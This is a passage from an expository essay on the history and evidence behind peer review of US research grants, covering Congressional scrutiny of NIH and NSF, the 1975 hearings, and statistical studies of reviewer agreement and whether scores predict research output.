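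Laird probably blames the project grant for too much of this growth. He counts 936 science and engineering doctorates in 1945 and 41,342 in 2016, a 44-fold rise, but 1945 was a wartime low. Stephan's count rises about 17-fold between 1940 and 2011. Other policies also produced scientists. The GI Bill paid for veterans to go to university, federal fellowships supported doctoral students, and until 1968 graduate students could postpone military service. The baby boom then filled universities with students who needed teachers. The country would have had many more scientists by 1970 even if the government had paid universities in lump sums. The project grant's distinctive effect was to make scientists' careers depend so heavily on winning the next competition.

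In 1960 a presidential advisory panel under the chemist Glenn Seaborg asked for more federal money, including for salaries, but warned against making professors responsible for raising their own pay. According to Turner and Chubin, the sociologist Edward Shils wrote a memo at the University of Chicago in 1970 insisting that grant money should play no part in hiring. Universities nevertheless began to rate their science departments by the grants they won. By 1970 a professor who lost a grant competition might have had to dismiss her assistants and find part of her own salary, whereas in 1950 she might have had to do without some equipment. Professors therefore had a much stronger interest in knowing how agencies reached their decisions.

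### The Fountain committee and Weinberg's criteria

Congress first examined how NIH managed its money. By 1960 NIH's budget was about $400 million a year, and L. H. Fountain, a Democrat from North Carolina, led a House subcommittee investigating its management. In reports from 1961 and 1962, the subcommittee criticised NIH for examining applicants' budgets too loosely and for knowing too little about how universities spent the money.

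NIH's director, James Shannon, replied that later budget adjustments were trivial compared with choosing good people and good ideas. Shannon was right that careful accounting cannot rescue a worthless project. But a study section sees a proposal before any money has been spent, so it cannot check whether the university later buys what it said it would. Even at NSF, as Stephan notes, skilful administrators and scientists could move money between budget categories after an award. Shannon did not persuade Fountain, and NIH tightened its spending rules.

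NIH had already found another way to reassure politicians. During the 1950s it let its approval rate fall from 65 per cent to the low 50s. Stephan attributes this partly to a shortage of money, but also to a deliberate decision to show Congress and the President that NIH funded only high-quality research. The number of rejections was becoming evidence that the agency was careful, although an agency can reject many applications and still fund the wrong ones.

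Fountain's inquiry did not touch the question of how much money each field of science should get. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took that up in 1963 in an essay called *Criteria for Scientific Choice*. He separated two kinds of criteria. Internal criteria concern how well a field can do its work: whether it is ready to make progress and whether its scientists are competent. External criteria concern why society should pay for the work at all, and Weinberg named three:

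- **Technological merit:** whether the research will help to achieve a practical goal that is itself worth achieving.
- **Scientific merit:** how much the research will contribute to neighbouring fields.
- **Social merit:** whether it will serve human welfare and values.

Weinberg rated molecular biology highly on both kinds of criteria. High-energy physics had excellent people and exciting problems, but he thought it too remote from other sciences and from practical concerns to justify its cost as easily. He was also unenthusiastic about sending people into space.

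A panel of seven microbiologists can judge whether the soil bacterium project is sound and whether the biologist can carry it out. They are less well placed to judge whether the country should spend the money on microbiology or on oceanography, and they have an obvious interest in the answer. Weinberg compared the members of such a panel to people acting as judge, jury, plaintiff and defendant in the same case. He proposed giving scientists from neighbouring fields a say. This would help in judging scientific merit, but those scientists would have no special expertise in human welfare either. Weinberg also gave no rule for weighing one kind of merit against another, so his criteria could improve an argument about budgets but not settle it.

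### Two ways to trace an invention

Even if scientists could not predict which research would be useful, it might be possible to count afterward how much had been. The Defense Department tried this in the mid-1960s with a study, Project Hindsight. Teams of scientists and engineers examined about 20 military systems, including missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. They compared each system with an older one that did a similar job, and listed the technical advances that made the newer one better. Then they traced each advance to the research or development behind it, and recorded who had done that work and why.

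The teams identified about 700 such pieces of work, which they called events, and classified 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all of the science was done to meet a practical need, usually a military one. Only 0.3 per cent of the events, about two, came from science with no practical aim. The historian of science Melinda Baldwin writes that these findings led some legislators and commentators to question spending on science more broadly (*In referees we trust?*, 2017).

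NSF, which existed to fund the kind of research that had done badly in Hindsight, commissioned its own study from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, known as TRACES, appeared in 1968. It traced the research behind five innovations, in some cases back fifty years or more: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, a class of magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and a chemical technique for trapping unstable molecules in frozen gas. Of some 340 key events, about 70 per cent were research without a practical mission, 20 per cent were research with one, and 10 per cent were development.

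Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the researchers looked. Hindsight mostly covered the 20 years before a system came into use. TRACES found that research without a practical mission was most common between 20 and 30 years before an innovation. If the same pattern held for weapons, the Hindsight teams did not look back far enough to find most of this research.

Hindsight's comparison also left out any science that the old and new systems shared. A 1960 radar and a 1945 radar both depend on the theory of electromagnetism, so that theory cannot explain why the later one is better. Hindsight's leaders acknowledged that the weapons rested on a great deal of older theory, but their method counted no events from it. TRACES included any research that had contributed substantially to the innovation, however old. Hindsight also studied improvements to existing weapons, which are mostly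 a matter of engineering, while TRACES studied innovations such as the contraceptive pill, which required people to discover how hormones work.

The two sets of results can therefore both be true. Science with no practical aim may do little to improve the next generation of weapons and still be essential to inventions 25 years later. But neither study could show that such science was worth its cost. Both began with successes and worked backwards, so they left out research that had led nowhere. They also counted every event equally, whether a minor improvement or a major discovery, and did not compare the events' costs with their value.

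TRACES was an awkward defence to offer Congress. If the useful results of undirected research usually take 20 to 30 years to arrive, nobody voting on NSF's budget in 1968 could expect to check them before 1988. Legislators who wanted to know whether that year's money was well spent needed something they could observe that year, and the quality of the selection process was an obvious candidate.

Congress decided that the military should not pay for undirected research. In 1969 Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, secured an amendment that barred the Defense Department from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but by then agencies and universities understood that it did not want the military to fund such work. NSF took over some of the research that the armed services gave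 up. This research had to be defended as science at NSF, whereas military funding had protected it from scrutiny since the postwar years, when the navy paid for botanists and logicians, because few legislators wanted to cut defence.

### Golden Fleeces and the 1975 hearings

By 1975 relations with the Soviet Union had improved, inflation and unemployment were high, and Congress was looking for things to cut. That March William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, began giving a monthly Golden Fleece Award to the project he considered the worst use of public money. The first two awards went to projects funded by NSF. One was a sociological study of why people are attracted to each other, and Proxmire told NSF to "get out of the love racket". The other was research by the psychologist Ronald Hutchinson on why rats, monkeys and humans clench their jaws under stress. Hutchinson sued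 for libel and eventually got a public apology. *Golden Fleece 2.0?* (Baldwin, 2014) recounts that Proxmire's opponents enjoyed pointing out that his legal defence had cost taxpayers more than $100,000.

Projects are easy to mock by their titles, and a study of jaw-clenching could well help explain how animals respond to stress. But Proxmire also made a serious criticism in a statement to the House, arguing that NSF's peer review kept giving money to established people, ideas and institutions. Researchers with NSF grants published in leading journals, their publications helped them win more grants, and the same people later became reviewers and editors. Truman had objected to the 1947 bill on similar grounds, that scientists would be distributing public money among themselves.

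Two Republican congressmen challenged NSF on other grounds. Robert Bauman of Maryland proposed requiring congressional approval for every NSF grant. John Conlan of Arizona asked why NSF had paid for school courses he disliked, above all *Man: A Course of Study*, a social science course that critics in his state accused of teaching moral relativism. He called NSF "a creature of Congress" (quoted in Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review*) and said it must answer to Congress and the taxpayers.

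Conlan asked NSF for the reviews of these projects and the names of the reviewers. At the time NSF did not show reviews even to applicants, who received a short summary written by a government employee. H. Guyford Stever, NSF's director, refused, saying that reviewers had expected their reviews to be confidential. Conlan replied that he sat on the committee that oversaw NSF, and again demanded the complete, verbatim reviews. He suspected that NSF staff chose whatever projects they liked and ignored reviewers who disagreed.

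A House subcommittee heard the dispute over six days in July 1975. Conlan's charge partly described how NSF was meant to work, since its programme officers treated reviews as advice. But an outsider could not tell from the summaries whether an officer had overruled the reviewers for a good reason or misrepresented them. Conlan wanted NSF to publish the reviews with the reviewers' names. NSF's leaders argued that reviewers would not be candid if applicants knew who they were. Both arguments had merit, because anonymity protects reviewers who criticise a powerful colleague as well as those who want to damage a rival.

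NSF kept the names secret and gave way on the rest. From 1 January 1976, it sent applicants the full text of their reviews. It also set up an audit office to check that programme officers were taking both favourable and unfavourable reviews into account. The biologist whose proposal NSF rejects today receives her anonymous reviews because of this compromise. (The hearings also led to an experiment in which new reviewers scored proposals that NSF had already judged.)

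Although Congress dropped the proposals for direct control of grants, NSF's education programmes shrank considerably after the hearings, and *Man: A Course of Study* lost almost all of its funding. Peer review had protected the way NSF chose grants, but it could not protect a programme that enough members of Congress disliked.

The hearings also shifted power from NSF staff to the professors who reviewed proposals. Conlan had attacked the staff's discretion, arguing that they gave expert reviewers too little weight. The reforms addressed this complaint by making it harder for a programme officer to depart from the reviews. His demand for public accountability thus gave more influence to people who did not answer to voters, at the expense of civil servants in an agency that Congress oversaw.

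### Baldwin's argument

In *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of "Peer Review"* (*Isis*, 2018), Baldwin treats the 1975 hearings as the turning point in a larger history. She argues that people came to regard peer review as central to science only in the late twentieth century. In the 1970s, those who paid for American research wanted it to be accountable, while scientists wanted to keep their influence over who got the money. In her account, scientists responded that expert review made science credible, which let them describe taking decisions away from experts as a corruption of science.

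Peer review used to be optional. According to Baldwin's *Peer Review* (2020), private funders such as the Rockefeller Foundation generally left decisions to their own employees before the Second World War. Many journals did much the same. In 1936 Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from the *Physical Review* because its editor had shown it to an outside expert without his permission. *Nature* did not consult outside referees systematically until 1973, Baldwin told The Scholarly Kitchen (*The Rise of Peer Review*, 2018). The journal kept its reputation throughout that time, which suggests that readers did not consider unreviewed science unreliable.

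Baldwin also traces the history of the term. Scientists had usually spoken of "refereeing". "Peer review" came into use in the 1960s, mostly for NIH's grant panels and for doctors' checks on one another's work. When the physician Irvine Page listed the term's meanings in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1973, he did not include the review of journal articles, but the term had gained that meaning by the end of the decade. Baldwin thinks the new name helped scientists because only another specialist can be a specialist's peer, whereas anyone might be a referee. The name therefore implied that members of Congress should not take part in the process.

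Her most direct evidence is the roughly 1,000-page record of the 1975 hearings. Many witnesses defended expert review as more than a convenient way to sort proposals, and one called it "an integral feature of 'the scientific method'". The subcommittee's chairman, James Symington, reported that witnesses overwhelmingly considered the system sound. Soon afterwards, the editor of *Physics Today* wrote that a society increasingly dependent on science would need more peer review.

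The hearings are good evidence of how scientists defended themselves but weaker evidence that they believed something new, since people rarely claim that a procedure is indispensable until someone threatens it. Steelman's report had already presented judgement by peers as an attraction of grants in 1947, and NIH had been using study sections since 1946. Baldwin describes the early study sections as panels of in-house or NIH-affiliated experts. If so, outside review came to NIH later than Van Slyke's account of 1946 suggests. Peer review was well established in federal grant-making before Congress attacked it, but scientists changed what they claimed for it.

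Baldwin's explanation also fits grants better than journals. *Nature* adopted systematic refereeing two years before the hearings, and the *Physical Review* had done so in the 1960s. Baldwin also says that some journals changed because their editors had too many papers to read. *Science* began sending papers to outside referees in the 1950s because its editorial board members were tired of refereeing hundreds of them. But overwork doesn't explain why people came to distrust journals that didn't use outside referees. For that, Baldwin points to foreign editors who found the American attitude to peer review strange. In 1989 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, complained that Americans expected far too much of peer review, but it then used more referees, partly for fear of losing American authors and readers.

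Baldwin makes the fairly cautious claim that the episode "both reflected and helped cement" the belief that peer review was central to science. This allows for older causes, and read that way the claim is persuasive. Politicians wanted evidence that scientists were spending public money responsibly, but the benefits of the research were decades away. Peer review gave them a procedure they could inspect while leaving the scientific judgement to scientists. But agreement that experts should judge proposals is not evidence that they judge them well, and the witnesses in 1975 mostly drew on experience rather than measurements.

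### Checks on integrity

Peer review of proposals helped choose projects but did not show that scientists reported their results honestly, which was the first of the two assumptions Guston identified in the postwar bargain. In 1981 a House subcommittee under Al Gore, then a Tennessee congressman, held hearings after several cases of fabricated data in medical research. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, told the subcommittee that the press had greatly exaggerated the problem and that science already corrected itself effectively.

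Handler's confidence had some basis, since other scientists may fail to repeat a false result and stop relying on it. But this can take years, and it works best on results that matter enough for someone to repeat them. Even when it corrects the record, it may not identify who was at fault or recover the grant money. Some universities had handled accusations against their own staff slowly or badly, and a university that depends on a professor's grants has a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

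In 1985 Congress required institutions that received research money from the Public Health Service, which includes NIH, to have procedures for investigating misconduct. NIH created an Office of Scientific Integrity in 1989. In 1992 the health department replaced it with the Office of Research Integrity, outside NIH, so that NIH would no longer police the grants it awarded.

An outside office can also get things wrong. John Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, led a long congressional investigation into a 1986 paper by the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and others. The Office of Research Integrity concluded in 1994 that Imanishi-Kari had committed misconduct, but an appeals panel cleared her in 1996. Scientists who had warned against letting politicians police laboratories could cite the case, although the appeals panel was also part of the government.

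Under the new system scientists still policed themselves, but the government now checked whether they did instead of assuming it. A university normally investigates an accusation first, with the help of academics who understand the work. It has to follow rules and report to the federal office, which reviews what it has done.

### Checks on productivity

The other assumption was that research left to scientists would eventually benefit the public. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 addressed what happened after a discovery by letting universities, other non-profit organisations and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they made with federal money. Before then, each agency had its own policy. Some kept the patents for the government, and others let universities have them by special agreement.

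Suppose the biologist's work on DNA repair suggests a new kind of antibiotic. Under the Act, her university has to tell NIH or NSF about the invention and decide whether to keep the rights. If it keeps them, it must seek a patent and share the royalties with her. It can then give a drug company an exclusive licence, which makes it safer for the company to pay for trials. The government can use the invention without paying, and it can require the university to license it to someone else in certain circumstances, such as a failure to develop it.

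The Act was nearly the opposite of Kilgore's policy on patents. The argument that firms need protection before they will pay for development is convincing for a drug, which needs years of expensive trials. It is much weaker for a laboratory technique that other scientists could use as soon as they read about it. Patenting such a technique mainly adds a charge, and Arrow's objection to charging for knowledge applies in full.

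Bayh–Dole also changed the reason for trusting the system. In the postwar account, knowledge flowed from the laboratory to industry more or less by itself. The Act's sponsors assumed that it often would not, and gave universities and inventors a financial reason to transfer it. But the Act does not affect research that yields nothing to patent, including most mathematics and much of the research that Bush had in mind.

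Congress went further in 1993 with the Government Performance and Results Act, which required agencies across the federal government to write strategic plans, set annual performance goals, and report each year on whether they had met them. These requirements suited some agencies better than others. An agency that sends out benefit payments can count how many arrive on time. NSF could count grants and published papers, but neither count would measure how much anyone had learned. A target for important discoveries would commit NSF to results that neither it nor its grantees could control.

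In such cases, the Act allowed an agency to describe successful performance in words instead of numbers, with the approval of the White House budget office. NSF did this and asked committees of outside experts to judge whether its programmes had succeeded. In 1999 a National Academies committee endorsed expert review as the best way to evaluate federal research under the Act. The scientific agencies therefore relied mainly on expert review to show Congress whether research chosen by experts had produced results.

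This is less circular than it sounds, because a committee looking at five years of published results has far more to go on than a panel reading a proposal, and can compare those results with other work in the field. But the committee usually comes from the same scientific community as the people who chose the grants. It is better able to tell Congress whether NSF's microbiology is excellent than whether the country needed so much of it, which was Weinberg's question in 1963.

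In 1997, NSF brought part of Weinberg's question into the review of individual proposals. Since 1981 it had judged proposals on the competence of the researchers, the intrinsic merit of the research, its usefulness or relevance, and its effect on the country's capacity to do science. Reviewers paid much more attention to the first two criteria than to the others. With the new demand for results in mind, the National Science Board replaced the four criteria with two, intellectual merit and broader impacts. Broader impacts covered benefits to society, teaching, wider participation in science, and better research facilities.

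At first, reviewers did not take broader impacts seriously, and many applicants hardly mentioned them. In 2002 NSF began returning proposals that failed to address both criteria. But a panel of microbiologists has no special skill in judging whether the biologist's plan to teach schoolchildren about bacteria will work, or whether it is worth more than another applicant's plan to train technicians. NSF could tell Congress that every grant had passed a test of public benefit, although the test depended on scientists' judgement of matters outside their specialty.

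### Did the old contract end?

In a 2000 essay, which Lisa Margonelli quotes in Issues in Science and Technology, Guston argued that the new institutions "spell the end of the social contract for science". The old arrangement had been cheap to run because the government took integrity and productivity on trust. Offices that investigate misconduct and laws that reward universities for useful inventions replace that trust with "monitoring and incentives". His case is strong on its own terms, because he had defined the contract by two assumptions, and by the 1990s Congress had acted as though neither was safe.

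The change was less abrupt than the word "end" suggests. Fountain's subcommittee was already unwilling to assume good management in 1961, and Mansfield's amendment made military funding conditional on military relevance in 1969. When Harvey Brooks described support as "free of strings" in 1988, eight years after Bayh–Dole, he was describing an ideal that Congress had been cutting back for more than 25 years.

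Margonelli cites an analysis which found that federal spending on science generally rose between 1980 and 2020, and that Republicans allocated more than Democrats over time. Guston and the psychologist Kenneth Keniston observed in 1994 that the argument for funding science had become much looser after the Cold War. Politicians now treated innovation based on science as a general remedy for the country's economic troubles. They were more willing to check on scientists than they had been in 1950, but still willing to believe that science as a whole would bring economic returns.

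Scientists also kept most of their influence over the choice of projects. Laird, citing Guston and Keniston's 1994 book, calls peer review part of the social contract. If it was, an important part of the contract survived, which counts against Guston. But Guston's case in 2000 rested on the two assumptions, which Congress had stopped relying on. University scientists kept their influence by accepting more supervision before and after the award: fuller reviews, audits of programme officers, rules on misconduct, and a required statement of public benefit.

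Peer review had developed alongside the old trust in scientists, but by the 1990s it had also taken over much of that trust's role. In 1946 Van Slyke could offer scientists freedom and ask for little in return. By 1997 agencies defended individual grants by pointing to the experts who had scored the proposals, and whole programmes by pointing to the experts who had reviewed the results. Congress had accepted the experts' judgement in place of benefits it could not yet see, before anyone had established how often two groups of experts would choose the same proposals.

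## Do reviewers agree, and do their scores predict results?

Peer review can fail because reviewers disagree so much that whether a proposal is funded depends on who reads it, or because they agree and are wrong. Reliability is how closely different reviewers' scores for the same proposal match. Predictive validity is how well the scores forecast what the funded research achieves. Low reliability limits predictive validity, because a score that is mostly luck cannot forecast much, but high reliability does not guarantee it. If every reviewer gave top marks to the most famous applicants, the reviewers would agree perfectly without having learned anything from the proposals.

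### Repeating NSF's reviews

In 1981 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon published the results of the experiment that followed the 1975 hearings. *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes the design. The researchers took 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of NSF's programmes in chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then had new reviewers assess all 150 by post, as NSF's own reviewers had done. In both rounds, each proposal got slightly fewer than four reviews on average.

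For each programme, the researchers ranked the 50 proposals by their average NSF rating and again by their average new rating. They counted a proposal as a reversal of NSF's decision if it fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. A quarter of the proposals were reversals. Tossing a coin would have reversed half the proposals, so the result was midway between full agreement and chance. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about equally on the proposal and applicant and on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

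*Refereeing and Peer Review* (Garfield, 1993) reports that an earlier phase of the same project found that NSF's decisions closely followed reviewers' ratings. Conlan was therefore largely wrong to suspect that NSF's staff ignored their reviewers. However, equally qualified reviewers would often have given different ratings. Physicists agreed with one another no more than social scientists did, which surprised people who thought physics was more settled.

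Harnad thought "reversal" was an exaggeration. The old and new averages correlated at between 0.60 and 0.66, and counting reversals only restated those correlations more dramatically. He was right, because if ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 puts about 28 per cent of proposals in different halves of the two rankings. He also pointed out that no programme officer had made a second decision. Officers read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and in economics they consulted a panel that the experiment did not repeat. A full test of NSF would have required a second set of officers to decide what to fund using the new reviews. But these objections concern how NSF used the ratings, and they do not make the ratings more consistent.

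### How many reviewers are enough?

Researchers usually express reliability as a number between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.2, a fifth of the variation comes from the proposals and the rest comes from other things, such as the reviewer's tastes, knowledge and mood.

Averaging several reviews helps because individual errors partly cancel out. With three independent reviewers, the error part of the variation shrinks from 0.8 to a third of that, about 0.27, while the part due to the proposals stays at 0.2. The reliability of the average is then 0.2 divided by 0.47, or about 0.43. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer for any number of reviewers n, where r is the reliability of one:

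reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The table applies the formula to a reliability of 0.2. It also gives the chance that a proposal whose true quality is in the top tenth will score in the top tenth, assuming that quality and errors both follow bell curves.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Approximate chance that a best-tenth proposal scores in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
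| 1 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 43% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 58% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 68% |

Three reviewers are much better than a lottery among all applicants, which would give such a proposal a 10 per cent chance, but they would still miss it more than half the time. Each extra reviewer helps less than the one before, and an agency would need sixteen for every proposal to reach a reliability of 0.8.

The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single review from the reliability of an average. The correlation of about 0.63 in the 1981 experiment is the reliability of an average of nearly four reviews, which implies that a single NSF reviewer had a reliability of about 0.3.

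The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If they all share a prejudice, averaging their scores does not remove it, and it raises the measured reliability by making the scores more alike.

### Experiments with NIH applications

NIH's reviewers meet and discuss applications, so the results for NSF's postal reviews might not apply to NIH. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested this by recreating NIH's process, and published their main results in 2018. They had 43 experienced reviewers assess the same 25 real applications, and found no agreement between individual reviewers in their scores or written criticisms.

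*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement between reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together, but different panels agreed no more than they would have by chance. Someone who sat on one of these panels could easily have concluded that experts agreed.

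Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a member of the team as saying that individual reviewers were "internally consistent" but differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers might find the same three faults but disagree about whether they were minor or fatal.

The choice of applications limits what the experiment can show about NIH. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that NIH had funded all of them, some immediately and others after revision. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from the proposals, so it falls when the proposals are all about equally good. Similarly, doctors who can tell a fever from good health would still rank 25 healthy people inconsistently by temperature.

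In a later experiment with a wider range of quality, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had funded. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only about 0.2, and it would take twelve reviewers to reach 0.5. Reviewers therefore agree poorly even when the proposals include unfunded ones, although these 48 may still have been more alike than everything NIH receives.

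### Evidence from other funders

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), comes from Norway and covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications from four funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. They averaged about 3.5 to 5 reviews per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. By the Spearman–Brown formula, they would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. The single-review figures are close to the estimate of 0.3 for NSF in the 1970s, so low reliability is neither new nor limited to American agencies.

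Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that adjusting marks for how harsh each reviewer is would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Reviewers who gave an application more time and effort disagreed slightly less, but specialists disagreed about 15 per cent more than general panel members did. The researchers had expected specialists to disagree less, and suggest that experts may notice more of the questions on which informed people differ.

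*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) is at least one apparent exception to the pattern. It reported very high agreement among the reviewers of a large European Union programme, both before and after they met. But reviewers can give similar marks and still rank proposals unreliably. At the Foundation Dam, a Norwegian funder, reviewers' marks differed least, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and reliability was also the lowest. The marks were close because nearly every application got a similar one, which is little help to a funder that has to choose between applications.

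Low reliability affects which applications get funded. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports an Australian analysis of 2,705 applications, in which researchers repeatedly redrew the scores to simulate choosing different reviewers. Of the 620 funded applications, 59 per cent would have missed out on funding in some of the redraws.

### Is disagreement a fault?

Harnad objected that Cole, Cole and Simon treated disagreement as randomness. Suppose one reviewer of the soil bacterium project is an expert on DNA repair who thinks the question important, and another is a statistician who thinks the experiment too small to answer it. They give the project very different scores, and both may be right. An agency that wanted agreement could choose two experts on DNA repair, but then nobody would notice that the experiment was too small.

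The Coles accepted part of this. Jonathan Cole told Garfield that reviewers disagreed "on rational grounds", such as how much weight to give an applicant's past work. In a comment printed with Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993), Stephen Cole argued more broadly that low reliability reflects how little scientists agree about new research in any discipline, rather than a defect in peer review. If so, better forms and training can improve reliability only to a limited extent.

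This is a good defence of reviewers but a weaker defence of paylines. The statistician's objection is useful if a programme officer reads it and asks the biologist whether she can enlarge the experiment, but much less useful if it only lowers an average score. If the biologist's funding depends on whether the statistician was free that month, it matters little to her that his objection was reasonable. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly argue that some disagreement is healthy, but that a funding decision is unreliable if a new set of reviewers would probably overturn it, whatever the cause.

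### Do scores predict results?

Researchers usually test whether scores predict results by comparing the scores of funded grants with the number of papers that later acknowledge them and how often those papers are cited. The early results for NIH were discouraging. An analysis of more than 400 grant renewals at its institute for general medical sciences found no correlation between scores and the number of papers. In 2014, Michael Lauer's group at the heart, lung and blood institute studied 1,492 cardiovascular grants and found that better scores were not associated with more citations. In 2015, the group tested whether scores could identify which of 6,873 grants over thirty years had produced a paper in the most-cited tenth. Wang reports that the scores achieved 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

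Li and Agha reached a more favourable conclusion in *Science* that year (the paper is reproduced with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*). They studied 137,215 R01s, the main type of NIH project grant, awarded between 1980 and 2008. They wanted to know whether reviewers added anything to what an official could learn from an applicant's CV. A panel might appear to predict success without reading the proposals, just by favouring applicants from elite universities, because researchers there tend to publish more highly cited work.

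Li and Agha therefore compared grants from the same study section in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, previous grants, career stage and university. The usual spread of scores, one standard deviation, was about 10 percentile points. Among applicants with statistically identical backgrounds, a score that much worse went with:

- 7 per cent fewer papers
- 15 per cent fewer citations
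- 22 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 per cent
- 14 per cent fewer patents that acknowledged the grant or cited papers from it

Adjusting for an applicant's earlier papers reduced the estimated effect on citations from about 20 per cent to 15 per cent. Also adjusting for the other details of the applicant's background hardly changed the estimate. This is fairly good evidence that the reviewers learned something from the proposals that was not on the CVs.

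Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) then reanalysed part of the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, objecting that the original sample included grants whose scores would have no chance of funding today. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54 per cent of the time. Among grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17 per cent produced either no papers or only papers that nobody cited.

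### How both results can be right

The two papers' numbers are compatible, although their conclusions sound contradictory. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, and 15 per cent of that is about 43. The standard deviation between grants was 574 citations, so a difference of 43 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation, which is about what Fang and colleagues found.

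The difference matters to an agency that makes thousands of grants. If NIH could choose 1,000 grants with scores 10 points better, it might expect roughly 43,000 more citations in total. But the scores are almost no help in predicting whether a biologist at the 9th percentile will do better work than one at the 12th. If the payline is at the 10th, NIH funds the first and rejects the second.

People often reconcile the evidence by saying that reviewers can tell good proposals from poor ones but cannot rank the good ones. Bornmann and Schweiger repeat this view in *Reforming research funding* (2025), and studies of agreement give it some support. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) found that pairs of reviewers put 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold, but only 33 to 35 per cent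 of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap is due to the scoring scale. Two reviewers can differ by a whole point on a weak application and both still reject it, while the same difference on a strong one can mean that only one of them would fund it.

Citation studies suggest that scores are most informative among the best-rated grants. Li and Agha found that a grant near percentile 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1 per cent than one near the 10th, about as many as the average grant produced in total. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but could not distinguish between those from the 3rd to the 20th. So reviewers do seem to recognise a few outstanding proposals, but NIH's paylines usually fell between the 10th and 20th percentiles,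 where scores predict least.

There is less evidence that reviewers keep out bad research. Li and Agha found no sign that grants with better scores produced fewer rarely cited papers. Reviewers probably do reject many hopeless proposals, since they so often agree about them. But their agreement doesn't show that those projects would have failed, and most rejected projects were never carried out.

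### The results nobody can see

Reviewers score every proposal, but nearly all these studies have results only for the ones that won funding. The proposals with the worst scores, for which the scores might have been most informative, are missing. Suppose that scores account for 16 per cent of the variation in results across all applicants, and that an agency funds the best-scored 15 per cent. If scores and results follow bell curves, scores will account for less than 4 per cent of the variation among the funded projects. Scores could therefore be fairly useful for judging the full set of applicants even if they correlate only weakly with results among funded projects.

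Lindner and Nakamura argued in 2015, according to Wang, that correlations among funded grants are therefore not a valid test of whether review scores predict results. They gave two further reasons. Agencies often renegotiate a project after the review, so the reviewers scored something slightly different from what the researchers did. And when an agency funds a proposal with a poor score, it usually has a reason.

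Li and Agha's data show the effect of such picking. About 1 per cent of their grants had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. This is probably because NIH staff made rare exceptions for proposals in which they saw something the reviewers had missed, and were often right. It is modest evidence for letting officials overrule scores, at least if they do so rarely.

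A grant pays for equipment and staff, so funded applicants would publish more than unfunded ones even if the agency chose them at random. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't by itself show whether reviewers picked the better proposals. Li and Agha left out unfunded applicants for this reason.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave NIH extra money, and its heart, lung and blood institute used some of it to fund 165 grants that had missed the payline. Lauer's group compared them with 458 that had met it. The grants that had missed the payline were smaller and shorter, but the two groups did not differ significantly in citations per million dollars. This fits the view that scores near a payline do little to predict results, but it doesn't show how proposals far below the payline would have done.

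Wang avoided the problem by studying papers instead of grants. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large computer science conference, publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, and authors can publish rejected papers elsewhere. Wang followed 10,625 papers that the conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10 per cent more papers each year, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have put the added papers about 6.6 percentile points higher in the citation ranking than choosing at random. The average score was therefore still of some use in predicting citations among rejected papers. However, these reviewers were reading finished work, which should be easier to judge than a plan, and Wang could trace later citations for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers.

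### What citations miss

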